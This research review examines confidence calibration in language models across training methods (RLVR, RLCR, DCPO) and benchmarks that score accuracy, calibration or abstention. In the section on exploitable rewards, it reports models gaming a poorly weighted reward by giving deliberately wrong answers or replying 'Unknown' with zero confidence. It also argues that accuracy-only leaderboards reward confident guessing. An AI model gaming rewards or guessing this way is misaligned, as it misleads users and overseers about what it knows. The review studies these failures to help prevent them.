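The repair made the model's confidence a better guide to when it should look up documents. In a test on trivia questions, the model did so whenever its confidence in an answer was below a threshold. Before the repair, raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions it looked up only from 25% to 31%, because most confidence scores were close to 0 or 100%. After the repair, with a threshold of 70%, the model looked up 58% of questions and gained 95% of the accuracy available from looking up all of them.

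### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

A reasoning model's confidence can change as it works, so it matters when researchers measure it. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mixture of mathematics problems: supervised training on a larger model's correct solutions, RLVR with GRPO, and on-policy distillation, in which the model attempts a problem and learns to match the larger model's probabilities for each token.

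The study measured confidence by how strongly the model favoured a few candidates for the next token. This measure can rank questions or answers, but it is not a probability of being right, so the study reports no ECE.

| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, vote of all responses | Accuracy, vote of most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.4% | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised | 52.6% | 59.8% | 54.4% |
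| RLVR | 32.0% | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| Distillation | 64.4% | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Before reasoning, the RLVR model did worst, with an AUROC of 32%, which means it tended to be more confident on problems it would fail than on those it would solve. But this measurement used only the distribution of the first token, which may reflect how the model usually begins a response more than how difficult the problem is.

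Li and colleagues stopped responses mid-reasoning when confidence dropped too low. On competition problems, the gains were clearest for the model trained with supervision. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 18.8% to 26.9% with 30% of the usual tokens. The RLVR model peaked at 25.1% with half the tokens and fell to 22.9% with 30%, because its right and wrong responses looked alike early on.

The RLVR model did best after reasoning. The researchers sampled many responses to each problem and took a majority vote among either all the responses or the most confident tenth. Using only the most confident responses raised the RLVR model's accuracy by an average of 5.4 points and lowered the accuracy of the supervised and distilled models. Just over half of the RLVR model's gain came from the 2025 AIME, which has only 30 problems, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

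Damani and colleagues found that token probabilities were almost useless after RLVR on mathematics, but they used only the tokens of the final answer, while Li and colleagues averaged over the whole response. This difference may be why the two results seem to conflict. The reasoning may still contain signs of uncertainty that have disappeared by the time the model writes its answer.

### Adding a Brier penalty to the reward

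RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, asks the model to state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 after each answer. The reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score. If an answer has a 0.6 chance of being right, the expected penalty at a stated confidence of 0.6 is

$$0.6 \times (1 - 0.6)^2 + 0.4 \times 0.6^2 = 0.24.$$

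If the model states a confidence of 1, the penalty is 0 when its answer is right and 1 when it is wrong. It is wrong 40% of the time, so the expected penalty is 0.40. Its average reward is then 0.20, compared with 0.36 if it states a confidence of 0.6.

A model could instead avoid the penalty by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence, but this earns 0. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states $p$ as its confidence, it earns $p - p(1-p) = p^2$ on average, which is never less than 0. Because $p^2$ increases with $p$, the model also earns the most by choosing the answer most likely to be right. In the example with three answers, the average rewards with honest confidence are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01.

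RLCR was about as accurate as RLVR on the kind of question used in training, but its ECE was 3% on HotpotQA, compared with RLVR's 37%, and 10% on mathematics, compared with 26%. RLCR also prompts the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, but most of the improvement came from the reward. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's ECE was 9% without the analysis, while the RLVR model's was 34% even with the same analysis prompt.

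### Rewards that a model can exploit

If the calibration penalty is too large relative to the reward for correctness, a model can earn more on hard questions by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, show this for a Brier penalty that counts double. An honest answer then earns $p - 2p(1-p) = p(2p-1)$ on average, which is negative when $p$ is below 0.5, while the deliberately wrong answer earns 0. With a log loss penalty at its ordinary weight, the cut-off is about 0.65.

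The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and a version of HotpotQA with some of the evidence missing. Compared with rewarding correctness alone, the doubled penalty lowered accuracy from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. On one set of mathematics problems, accuracy fell almost to zero. When the Brier score or log loss was the whole reward, accuracy was close to zero on every dataset, because the model could learn to reply "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which is perfectly calibrated but useless. With the ordinary Brier penalty, accuracy stayed close to that of the model trained only for correctness.

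Tan and colleagues also compared eight rewards that do not encourage deliberate mistakes. Rewarding only correctness generally left the most overconfidence in two Qwen models and a Gemma model. This supports the argument from the three answers, since the versions of each model differed only in their reward.

Even a proper scoring rule can produce overconfidence if the training algorithm distorts the reward. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B to predict the outcomes of gene experiments and rewarded it with the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. ECE was 29% with GRPO but 4% with PPO and RLOO. GRPO did worse because it divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation, and removing that step also brought its ECE down to 4%.

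Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the model makes two predictions, 0.7 and 0.8. If the event happens, 0.8 scores better by 0.13. If it doesn't, 0.7 scores better by 0.41. On average 0.7 scores better, because 0.3 × 0.41 is more than 0.7 × 0.13. Dividing by the standard deviation of the two scores makes the differences equal in size, so 0.8 is favoured because it scores better 70% of the time. Repeating this drives predictions towards 0 or 1. The problem comes from one common algorithm, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning must damage calibration.

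### Separating the training of reasoning from that of confidence

Ma and colleagues argue that a combined reward such as RLCR's makes the goals of accuracy and calibration interfere with each other. In an overconfident model, moving probability towards the responses in which it is most confident tends to improve accuracy, but it also raises average confidence further. They prove that the training direction that improves accuracy therefore conflicts with the one that improves calibration.

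The proof treats accuracy as fixed when deriving how to improve calibration, but greater accuracy itself narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy, which is how ECE fell in the paper's own GRPO run. The proof also doesn't contradict the theorem behind RLCR that the best possible model under the combined reward is both accurate and calibrated. The two goals may still interfere with each other during training.

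Their method, DCPO, applies the reward for correctness only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and a separate reward only to the tokens that state the confidence. The confidence reward is the negative distance between the stated confidence and a target. The target combines whether this answer was right with the share of right answers in its group.

Scoring confidence by its distance from a single outcome favours claiming certainty, as any linear scoring rule does. The target is therefore the group's share of correct attempts, which is 0.625 if five of eight are right.

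Across the five mathematics tests, DCPO had an accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 12.8%, while RLCR had 56.5% and 13.9%, so they differed mainly in accuracy. Plain GRPO's accuracy was 60.4%, but only 57.4% when it also had to state a confidence, so that requirement may explain part of RLCR's lower accuracy. Removing the separation of rewards from DCPO lowered its accuracy to 57.3% and raised its ECE to 25.8%. This is better evidence than the comparison with RLCR that separating the rewards helps.

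### How far trained confidence generalises

The RLCR model trained on HotpotQA had an ECE of 3% on that dataset and 21% on other tests. The 21% was much better than RLVR's 46%, but still far too high to treat the model's confidence as a probability.

ECE can also fall while a model's confidence becomes worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) trained models with three methods that reward calibrated confidence. ECE fell from about 24–26% to 8–14%, but AUROC also fell, from 71–74% to 64–68%. The models kept using a few high confidence values, so training had little variety to learn from. Supervised training beforehand roughly doubled the number of different values the models tried and kept AUROC higher.

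Another approach is to leave the reasoning model unchanged and train a companion model to judge its answers. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), a companion trained on mathematics also worked on factual questions. Companions used with versions of the model from other stages of training had an ECE between 9% and 12%. Companions transferred less well to models trained with RLCR, possibly because RLCR changes how a model reasons.

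In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) studied what models learn when trained to predict their own accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had found that such predictions were good on familiar kinds of question but often poor on others. Yax and colleagues trained ten open models on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Before answering, each model had to estimate the probability it would give to the correct option.

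Before training, the models' stated estimates had a correlation of 0.04 with their true accuracy. After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics they had not trained on. (The trained estimates came from an added output rather than from the models' words, so training may not account for the whole difference.)

The trained estimates often followed consistency instead of accuracy. Consistency is how strongly a model favours one option, right or wrong. On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's estimates correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model gave high estimates for many questions on which it reliably chose the same wrong answer. On arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, the correlation with accuracy was 0.99. But when Yax and colleagues took models trained on arithmetic and tested them on science and medicine, the estimates again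 followed consistency.

This kind of training may therefore teach a model to predict which familiar questions it tends to get wrong, but not to detect confident mistakes on unfamiliar ones. That could be a particular problem after RLVR, which makes both right and wrong answers more consistent. However, Yax and colleagues did not let their models reason before answering, and signs of doubt in a long chain of thought might provide more evidence that an answer is wrong.

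## Leaderboards that score only correct answers

RLVR gives a model one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. Most public tests that developers use to compare models follow much the same rule, and did long before anyone used it for training. They measure whether a model has become more accurate, but not whether its confidence still matches its accuracy.

### The scoring rules of ImageNet, GLUE and MMLU

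In the ImageNet challenge, a program could name up to five objects for each photograph. It made a mistake only if none of them matched the photograph's one official label. According to the organizers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), they allowed several guesses because a photograph labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple. The score was

$$\text{top-5 error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{j}\, d(c_{ij}, C_i),$$

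where $N$ is the number of photographs, $C_i$ is the official label and $c_{ij}$ is the program's $j$th guess. The function $d$ is 0 if the two match and 1 if they don't.

Top-5 error was the main criterion. Researchers usually also reported top-1 error, which *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) defines as the share of images that a model classifies incorrectly. The organizers also calculated hierarchical error, which penalizes a mistake less if the predicted label is close to the correct one in ImageNet's tree of categories, and found that all three measures ranked the competitors in the same order. But all three depend only on which labels a model predicts, so their agreement doesn't show that a measure of confidence would have ranked the competitors the same way.

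GLUE, a benchmark from 2018, averages a model's scores on nine language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Depending on the task, the score is accuracy, a correlation or F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of true "yes" cases that it finds). SuperGLUE, a harder successor from 2019, uses similar scores. MMLU's score is the percentage of questions that a model answers correctly. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", the 2020 paper that introduced MMLU, also examined GPT-3's calibration, but the figure that developers quote, such as GPT-4's 86.4%, is accuracy.

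### Better calibration, same rank

Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to remove most of a ResNet's calibration error on CIFAR-100 without changing its error rate, so the recalibrated network would tie with the original on an accuracy leaderboard. The method keeps the labels in the same order, so top-5 and hierarchical error don't change either. F1 also stays the same if the model always answers with its most likely label.

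Improving calibration during training could lower a team's rank on the leaderboard, because the weight decay and stopping point that are best for calibration may not be best for accuracy.

A leaderboard could score probabilities as well as labels. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) describes such a comparison for ten ImageNet classifiers. The researchers ran each classifier on the 50,000 validation photographs, saved its probabilities, and calculated log loss and the Brier score alongside top-1 and top-5 error. Log loss and the Brier score need no extra runs of the model, but competitors would have to submit their probabilities.

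### What accuracy assumes about mistakes

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, treat each prediction as the basis for a decision to explain what accuracy leaves out. Suppose that acting when one shouldn't incurs a loss of $c$ and failing to act when one should incurs a loss of $1-c$. If the probabilities are calibrated, the best policy is to act whenever the probability is at least $c$. Accuracy measures the loss from mistakes only at $c = 1/2$, where both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

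For example, suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 90% chance of having a disease, but only 80 have it. If treating a healthy patient and failing to treat a sick one each count as a loss of 0.5, treating everyone gives a total loss of 20 × 0.5 = 10, and treating no one gives 80 × 0.5 = 40. A doctor should treat these patients whether the probability is 90% or 80%, so the overconfidence does no harm, and accuracy doesn't measure it.

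If the treatment is instead a dangerous operation, the loss might be 0.85 for operating on a healthy patient and 0.15 for failing to operate on a sick one. A doctor who believes the 90% will operate, for a total loss of 20 × 0.85 = 17, while one who knows the true figure is 80% will not, for a total loss of 80 × 0.15 = 12. The model's accuracy is the same as before, but its overconfidence now leads to the wrong decision.

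The Brier score is twice the average loss over all values of $c$ from 0 to 1 for a decision-maker who acts whenever the model's probability is at least $c$. (Flores and colleagues leave out the factor of two.) Log loss also adds up these losses, but it gives more weight to values of $c$ near 0 and 1, where one kind of mistake is far worse than the other.

### What machine learning papers report

Accuracy is the most common measure in surveys of published research, though the surveys differ in what they count. *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (2020) counted the benchmark datasets on which researchers reported each measure. Accuracy came first, at 38% of datasets, followed by precision at 16% and F-measures such as F1 at 13%.

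In *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) read 200 papers published between 2017 and 2021 at leading conferences on language, computer vision and medical imaging. Of the 195 that evaluated a model, 76 reported accuracy or error rate, and 74 reported an F-score or a closely related measure of overlap. Only 26 gave error bars or another indication of how much the results varied.

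The researchers sorted the measures into nine categories, none of which was for calibration. They chose these categories while reading the papers, which suggests that calibration error was rare in the sample. The likelihood category did include perplexity, a transformation of log loss. Hutchinson and colleagues point out that such evaluations consider only a model's predictions, not its confidence scores.

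They also suggest that researchers might prefer accuracy because accuracy on new examples is a reasonable test of whether a new learning method learns better than the old one. Someone deciding whether to use a model in a hospital needs to know more, including what happens when the model is wrong, so relying on accuracy alone is a problem there.

Flores and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, look through 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024: ICML, on machine learning in general; FAccT, on fairness and accountability; and CHIL, on health. These are the shares of papers with yes-or-no classifiers that reported each measure:

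| Measure | ICML | FAccT | CHIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55.8% | 61.3% | 33.6% |
| AUROC | not given | not given | 78.8% |
| Brier score | under 15% | under 15% | under 15% |
| Log loss | under 5% | under 5% | under 5% |

AUROC, the metric the health researchers prefer, doesn't measure calibration. For a yes-or-no classifier, it is the chance that a random "yes" case gets a higher probability than a random "no" case. It depends only on the order of the cases, so halving every probability leaves it unchanged.

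The survey doesn't measure how often papers reported ECE, because the researchers didn't include it in the list of measures they told Claude to look for. They checked a few papers by hand and found the counts for accuracy and AUROC reliable. They also note that, oddly, researchers commonly train classifiers on log loss, a proper score, but then choose between the finished models with a measure such as accuracy.

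### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Language models can also decline to answer, and accuracy scores this the same as a mistake. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues argue that this is one reason chatbots still make confident false statements after post-training.

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model assigns an answer any chance of being right, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining. For example, a model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 1,000 such questions, it would score about 3 points, while a model that always answered "I don't know" would score 0. The leaderboard would rank the guessing model higher, even though it gave about 997 false answers.

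Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten evaluations in mid-2025 to see how common this kind of scoring is. Eight came from HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, two leaderboards that combine several tests. The other two, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), have their own leaderboards.

| Evaluation | Task | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Harder version of MMLU | Right option |
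| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | Right option |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | Right option |
| BBH | 23 tasks from BIG-bench | Right option or exact match |
| MATH, hardest level | Competition mathematics | Match with known answer |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | Match with known answer |
| HLE | 2,500 questions from dozens of fields | Right option or match with known answer |
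| IFEval | Following written instructions | Instructions followed |
| SWE-bench | 2,294 software problems | Program passes its tests |
| WildBench | Requests from real users | Rating from 1 to 10 |

Nine of the ten benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, in which a language model rates each response. Under its instructions, a score of 3 or 4 is for a response that doesn't meaningfully help the user, which probably covers "I don't know". A fair response that contains factual errors can get 5 or 6, so WildBench may still rate a false answer above "I don't know".

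The review covers only the leaderboards' main tests. The full HELM collection has hundreds of evaluations, and some accept "I don't know", which is often the right answer in BBQ, a test of social bias. HLE also publishes a calibration error beside each model's accuracy, though accuracy is its main score.

### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions, counts wrong answers separately from questions that a model did not attempt. *Introducing SimpleQA* states that a model should get as many answers right as possible while getting few wrong. On OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues use SimpleQA to compare the older o4-mini with the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini.

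| Result | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No answer | 1% | 52% |

The older model, o4-mini, has slightly higher accuracy, but only 24% of the answers it gave were right, compared with 46% for the newer model. For every 100 questions, o4-mini gave 2 more right answers and 49 more wrong ones. A penalty of 0.05 points for each wrong answer would reverse the ranking. The older model is better only for a user who would accept about 25 extra wrong answers for each extra right one.

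The comparison shows how much a leaderboard can leave out when it reports only the accuracy figure from a test that measured more. It doesn't show why the models differ. They were trained differently, and the newer one may be better at identifying questions it would get wrong, or may just be more likely to decline any question.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests subtract points for wrong answers and tell the model how confident it should be before it answers. If the threshold is $t$, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right can then expect

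$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

points for giving it. This is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$.

With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives it as 2, but by its formula that is the penalty for a threshold of two thirds.) For a model with a confidence of 0.6, the expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should say "I don't know". At a confidence of 0.9, the expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so it should answer. Ordinary accuracy corresponds to a threshold of 0, with no penalty.

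Several Indian entrance exams already penalise wrong answers, and the American SAT once did. One difference between Kalai and colleagues' proposal and most earlier tests of hallucination is that the test states the confidence threshold in its instructions. Without a stated threshold, models that abstain often rank higher when the penalty is high and lower when it is low, so the ranking depends on an undisclosed penalty. When the threshold is stated, a single model can adjust how often it abstains and do well at every threshold.

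Second, they want the rule added to the tests that developers already care about, such as SWE-bench. They argue that a separate hallucination test would have little effect if hundreds of better-known tests continued to reward guessing.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applied the penalty but did not follow the first of these recommendations, because it did not tell the systems about it. It tested systems that look up documents before they answer, and deducted 4 points for each mistake, so a system should answer only if its confidence is at least 0.8. The scores measure how cautious each product normally is, but not whether it can adjust to a stated threshold.

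### Guessing and miscalibration are different problems

The argument about guessing explains why a model might rarely say "I don't know". It only partly explains miscalibrated probabilities, because a model can answer every question and still be calibrated. GPT-4's base model, for example, was well calibrated on MMLU questions that offered no way to abstain. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and these match how often each is right. Accuracy scoring rewards it for choosing the first option, but the score is the same whether it gives that option 40% confidence or 99%.

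Kalai and colleagues also distinguish hallucination from miscalibration. A model that gives every answer 0% confidence has no calibration error if all its answers are wrong, even though it hallucinates every time. If all its answers are right, it never hallucinates, but its calibration error is 100%.

Accuracy scoring can still contribute to overconfidence indirectly. If a test samples a model's answers at random from its probabilities, sharpening those probabilities raises the score, just as it raises the reward in RLVR. Developers who select models by accuracy may also choose overconfident ones, as happened when Guo and colleagues varied weight decay. A chatbot that learns to guess instead of admitting ignorance will also sound more confident than it should, even if its output probabilities are calibrated.

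The proposed rule also tests calibration only partially. With a single threshold of 0.75, a model's confidence affects its score only by being above or below 0.75. A model that is right 80% of the time gets the same score whether its confidence is 80% or 99%.

Using many thresholds would test the whole scale. To see this, multiply all the points by $1-t$, which doesn't change when answering pays. A right answer then earns $1-t$ and a wrong one costs $t$. Suppose a model with confidence $q$ answers whenever $q$ is above the threshold, and let $y$ be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

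$$\int_0^q (y - t)\,dt = qy - \frac{q^2}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\,y - (q-y)^2\,\bigr].$$

This is exactly half the reward in RLCR, which combines correctness with a Brier penalty. A benchmark that tested every threshold would therefore reward both accuracy and calibration, even though the model never stated a probability. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration, since a researcher can check it by comparing the model's rates of correct and wrong answers at different thresholds.

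The paper's explanation also assumes that developers shape their models to do well on leaderboards. That is plausible, but the paper has no experiment showing that changing the scoring changes the models. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini, so developers don't always put accuracy first.

### Objections to changing the scores

One worry is that models would refuse too often. In comments reported by IBM Think, Kate Soule, a product director for IBM's Granite language models, agreed that current tests put accuracy above everything else, but warned that a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would not be very useful either.

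With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the SimpleQA results would give gpt-5-thinking-mini a score of −56 per 100 questions and o4-mini −201. A program that always printed "I don't know" would beat both with a score of 0. The comparison is a little unfair because the prompts didn't mention the penalty, and a model that could judge its own confidence would abstain whenever answering would lower its expected score. But on a hard test with a high confidence threshold, a program that never answers could still rank above several useful models. Publishing the shares of right, wrong and missing answers beside the score would make such cases easy to spot.

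The threshold is also hard to choose. Ideally, the penalty would reflect the harm a wrong answer does, but Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the user. They argue that even an arbitrary threshold allows fair grading if the test instructions include it.

Medical statisticians have raised a related objection to the Brier score. It averages over every possible threshold, including ones no clinician would use. For a decision about a lymph node biopsy, for example, only thresholds between about 5% and 20% might be relevant. Flores and colleagues respond with versions of the Brier score and log loss that average over a chosen range. A language model benchmark could likewise average over high thresholds for medical questions and lower ones for trivia.

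A badly designed score could also do harm if developers trained on it. Tan and colleagues found this with rewards under which a deliberately wrong answer could score higher than an honest one. A log-loss penalty at its ordinary weight generally reduced accuracy, but at about a fifth of that weight, accuracy was similar to that of a model trained only for correctness. Kalai and colleagues' rule doesn't have this particular weakness, because a deliberately wrong answer scores worse than "I don't know" at any threshold above 0.

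Even good scoring would leave other causes of false statements. Soule expects hallucinations to continue and wants additional software to check whether evidence supports a model's statements. Santosh Vempala, who co-wrote the paper, told IBM Think that developers could also change pretraining to penalize "I don't know" less than a wrong prediction. But he warned that this might make models worse overall, since nobody fully understands why ordinary training on log loss works so well.

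Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that hallucination is mathematically inevitable. They list scoring that rewards guesses as one of four causes, along with flaws in the training data, a trade-off between creativity and accuracy, and limits on what any computer program can do. In one proof, they list all possible models and all possible questions, then define the true answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the true answer to the second question as something other than the second model's answer, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one question.

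This proof doesn't count against the new scoring rule, because it treats any output that differs from the true answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know". Another of their proofs uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop running, which no algorithm can answer in every case. In that proof, the model must reply yes or no and cannot abstain. Kalai and colleagues point out that a simple program could avoid hallucination altogether by answering from a fixed list of facts, doing arithmetic with a calculator and replying "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would never lose a point under the new rule, although it would know very little.

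## Benchmarks that report calibration or penalise wrong answers

A few benchmarks have measured more than accuracy. In 2022, BIG-bench and HELM calculated calibration from models' output probabilities. Since 2025, Humanity's Last Exam has published a calibration error based on models' stated confidence, and AA-Omniscience and RadLE 2.0 have deducted points for wrong answers.

### BIG-bench and HELM

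*Beyond the Imitation Game* (2022) introduced BIG-bench, a collection of 204 language tasks. Srivastava, Rastogi and colleagues calculated ECE and the Brier score on the multiple-choice tasks from the probabilities that models gave to the options. Calibration improved with model size but remained poor. A month later, Kadavath and colleagues reported good calibration on the same kind of task, partly because they labelled the options with letters. A benchmark's calibration figures can therefore depend on the question format as well as the model.

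BBH, a smaller set of tasks from BIG-bench, is the part of the benchmark that developers still use most. Its score counts only right answers and omits the full benchmark's calibration measures.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), from Stanford University, introduced HELM, a benchmark that measures calibration alongside accuracy, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. The researchers applied these seven kinds of measure to 16 core scenarios, covering 98 of the 112 possible combinations. They calculated ECE with ten bins, using the probability each model assigned to its own answer. They also measured accuracy on the 10% of answers with the highest confidence, which shows whether confidence helps identify correct answers.

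"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" (HELM) found no general relationship between accuracy and calibration across 30 models. More accurate models were worse calibrated on HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a passage, but better calibrated on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions.

The Stanford team nevertheless left calibration out of its later general leaderboards. HELM Lite, launched in December 2023, concentrates on capabilities and ranks models by accuracy and similar scores. HELM Capabilities, from 2025, averages scores on five tests. The team dropped calibration partly for simplicity, and probably also because HELM's method of measuring it needs token probabilities, which many developers of commercial chat models did not provide.

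### The calibration error of Humanity's Last Exam

A benchmark can avoid the access problem by asking models to state their confidence. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) did this in *Humanity's Last Exam* with 2,500 very hard questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. They asked each model for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, and used the model o3-mini to judge whether the answer matched the key.

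Their measure is the root mean square (RMS) calibration error:

$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error uses the same bins and gaps as ECE but squares the gaps before averaging, so large gaps count for more. If half of a model's answers fall in a bin with a gap of 10 points and half in a bin with a gap of 50, the ECE is 30% and the RMS error is 36%. The two measures are not interchangeable, and the RMS error is always at least as large as the ECE.

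These are some of the first results:

| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | 8.5% | 73% |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4% | 80% |

The average gap between confidence and accuracy is at most the RMS error and, because no gap exceeds 100%, at least the square of the RMS error. If GPT-4o was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was therefore between about 82% and 92%, although it got almost every question wrong.

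Phan and colleagues chose questions in a way that makes models look more overconfident than they would on an ordinary exam. They tested each candidate question on several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. About 13,000 questions passed this filter, from more than 70,000 attempts, and experts then picked the best. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 100 questions with 80% confidence and gets 80 right. If an examiner keeps only the 20 it got wrong, its accuracy on the new test is about zero while its confidence is still 80%, so selection alone makes it look about 80 points overconfident.

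The problem is worst for the models used as filters and should be smaller for later models, though these may share some of the same mistakes. Errors in the answer key also inflate the figure, because some confident correct answers are marked wrong. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated in July 2025 that about 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The benchmark's team partly confirmed this and has since released corrected versions.

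### Better accuracy or lower confidence

Calibration error on *Humanity's Last Exam* has fallen a good deal since the first results. On Scale AI's leaderboard of August 2025, the most accurate model had 25.3% accuracy and a calibration error of 50%. On Scale Labs' September 2026 update of the leaderboard, the top model has 54.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 39%.

Higher accuracy could account for nearly all of this improvement, even if models stated the same confidence as before. A model that stated 92% confidence in every answer would have a calibration error of 89% if it was right 3% of the time, and 37% if it was right 55% of the time. Those figures are very close to GPT-4o's in the first results and the top model's in 2026.

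However, confidence has clearly fallen in some models. The second model on the 2026 board was right 46.5% of the time and had a calibration error of only 20%, so its average confidence was at most about 67%. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar accuracy, at 20.3% and 21.6%, but their calibration errors were 34% and 72%. The average confidence of o3 was at most 54%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's was at least 73% if it was overconfident throughout.

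Scale Labs describes calibration error as an important measure, but two of the leaderboard's 55 entries are missing it. One of them is Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5, which was a new entry.

Calibration error is rarely reported outside Scale's leaderboard. Codesota's independent collection of *Humanity's Last Exam* results lists 74 scores, many of them copied from Scale, but reports only accuracy. Developers also generally quote accuracy alone. When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it advertised a score of 37.5% on the exam. Scale's leaderboard lists the same model with a calibration error of 57%, among the highest of the leading entries.

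### AA-Omniscience and its hallucination rate

Humanity's Last Exam measures how sure a model says it is, but gives it no credit for declining to answer. The instructions for AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, instead tell the model that admitting it doesn't know is better than giving a wrong answer, according to *Beyond Confidence* (2026), which reproduces one of the prompts. A language model wrote the benchmark's 6,000 factual questions from academic and industry sources. They cover six domains, including law, health and software engineering.

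The main score, the Omniscience Index, adds one point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for abstaining. The total runs from −100 to 100. Under Kalai and colleagues' proposed rule, a one-point penalty corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. But the prompt does not state that threshold, so a model must answer or abstain without an explicit cutoff.

The hallucination rate is a separate figure. Of all the questions that a model did not answer correctly, it is the share on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. If $a$ is the model's accuracy and $h$ its hallucination rate, then, leaving aside partly correct answers,

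$$\text{Omniscience Index} = 100\,\bigl[a - h(1-a)\bigr].$$

A higher hallucination rate doesn't always mean more false answers. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and the rest wrongly has a rate of 100%, but it gives 10 wrong answers per 100 questions. A model that answers 20% correctly, answers a fifth of the rest wrongly and declines the others has a rate of 20%, but it gives 16 wrong answers per 100.

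*AA-Omniscience* (2025) found that general ability did not reliably predict either figure. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the firm's overall intelligence index but scored poorly on this benchmark because they guessed so often. Llama 3.1 405B, an older and generally weaker model, scored higher than Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 Fast.

Hallucination rates still varied widely among leading models in autumn 2026. "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index..." (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1..." (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

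These figures measure abstention rather than calibration. A program that always prints "I don't know" has a hallucination rate of zero, while a model that answers every question has a rate of 100%, even if the confidence it states is perfectly calibrated.

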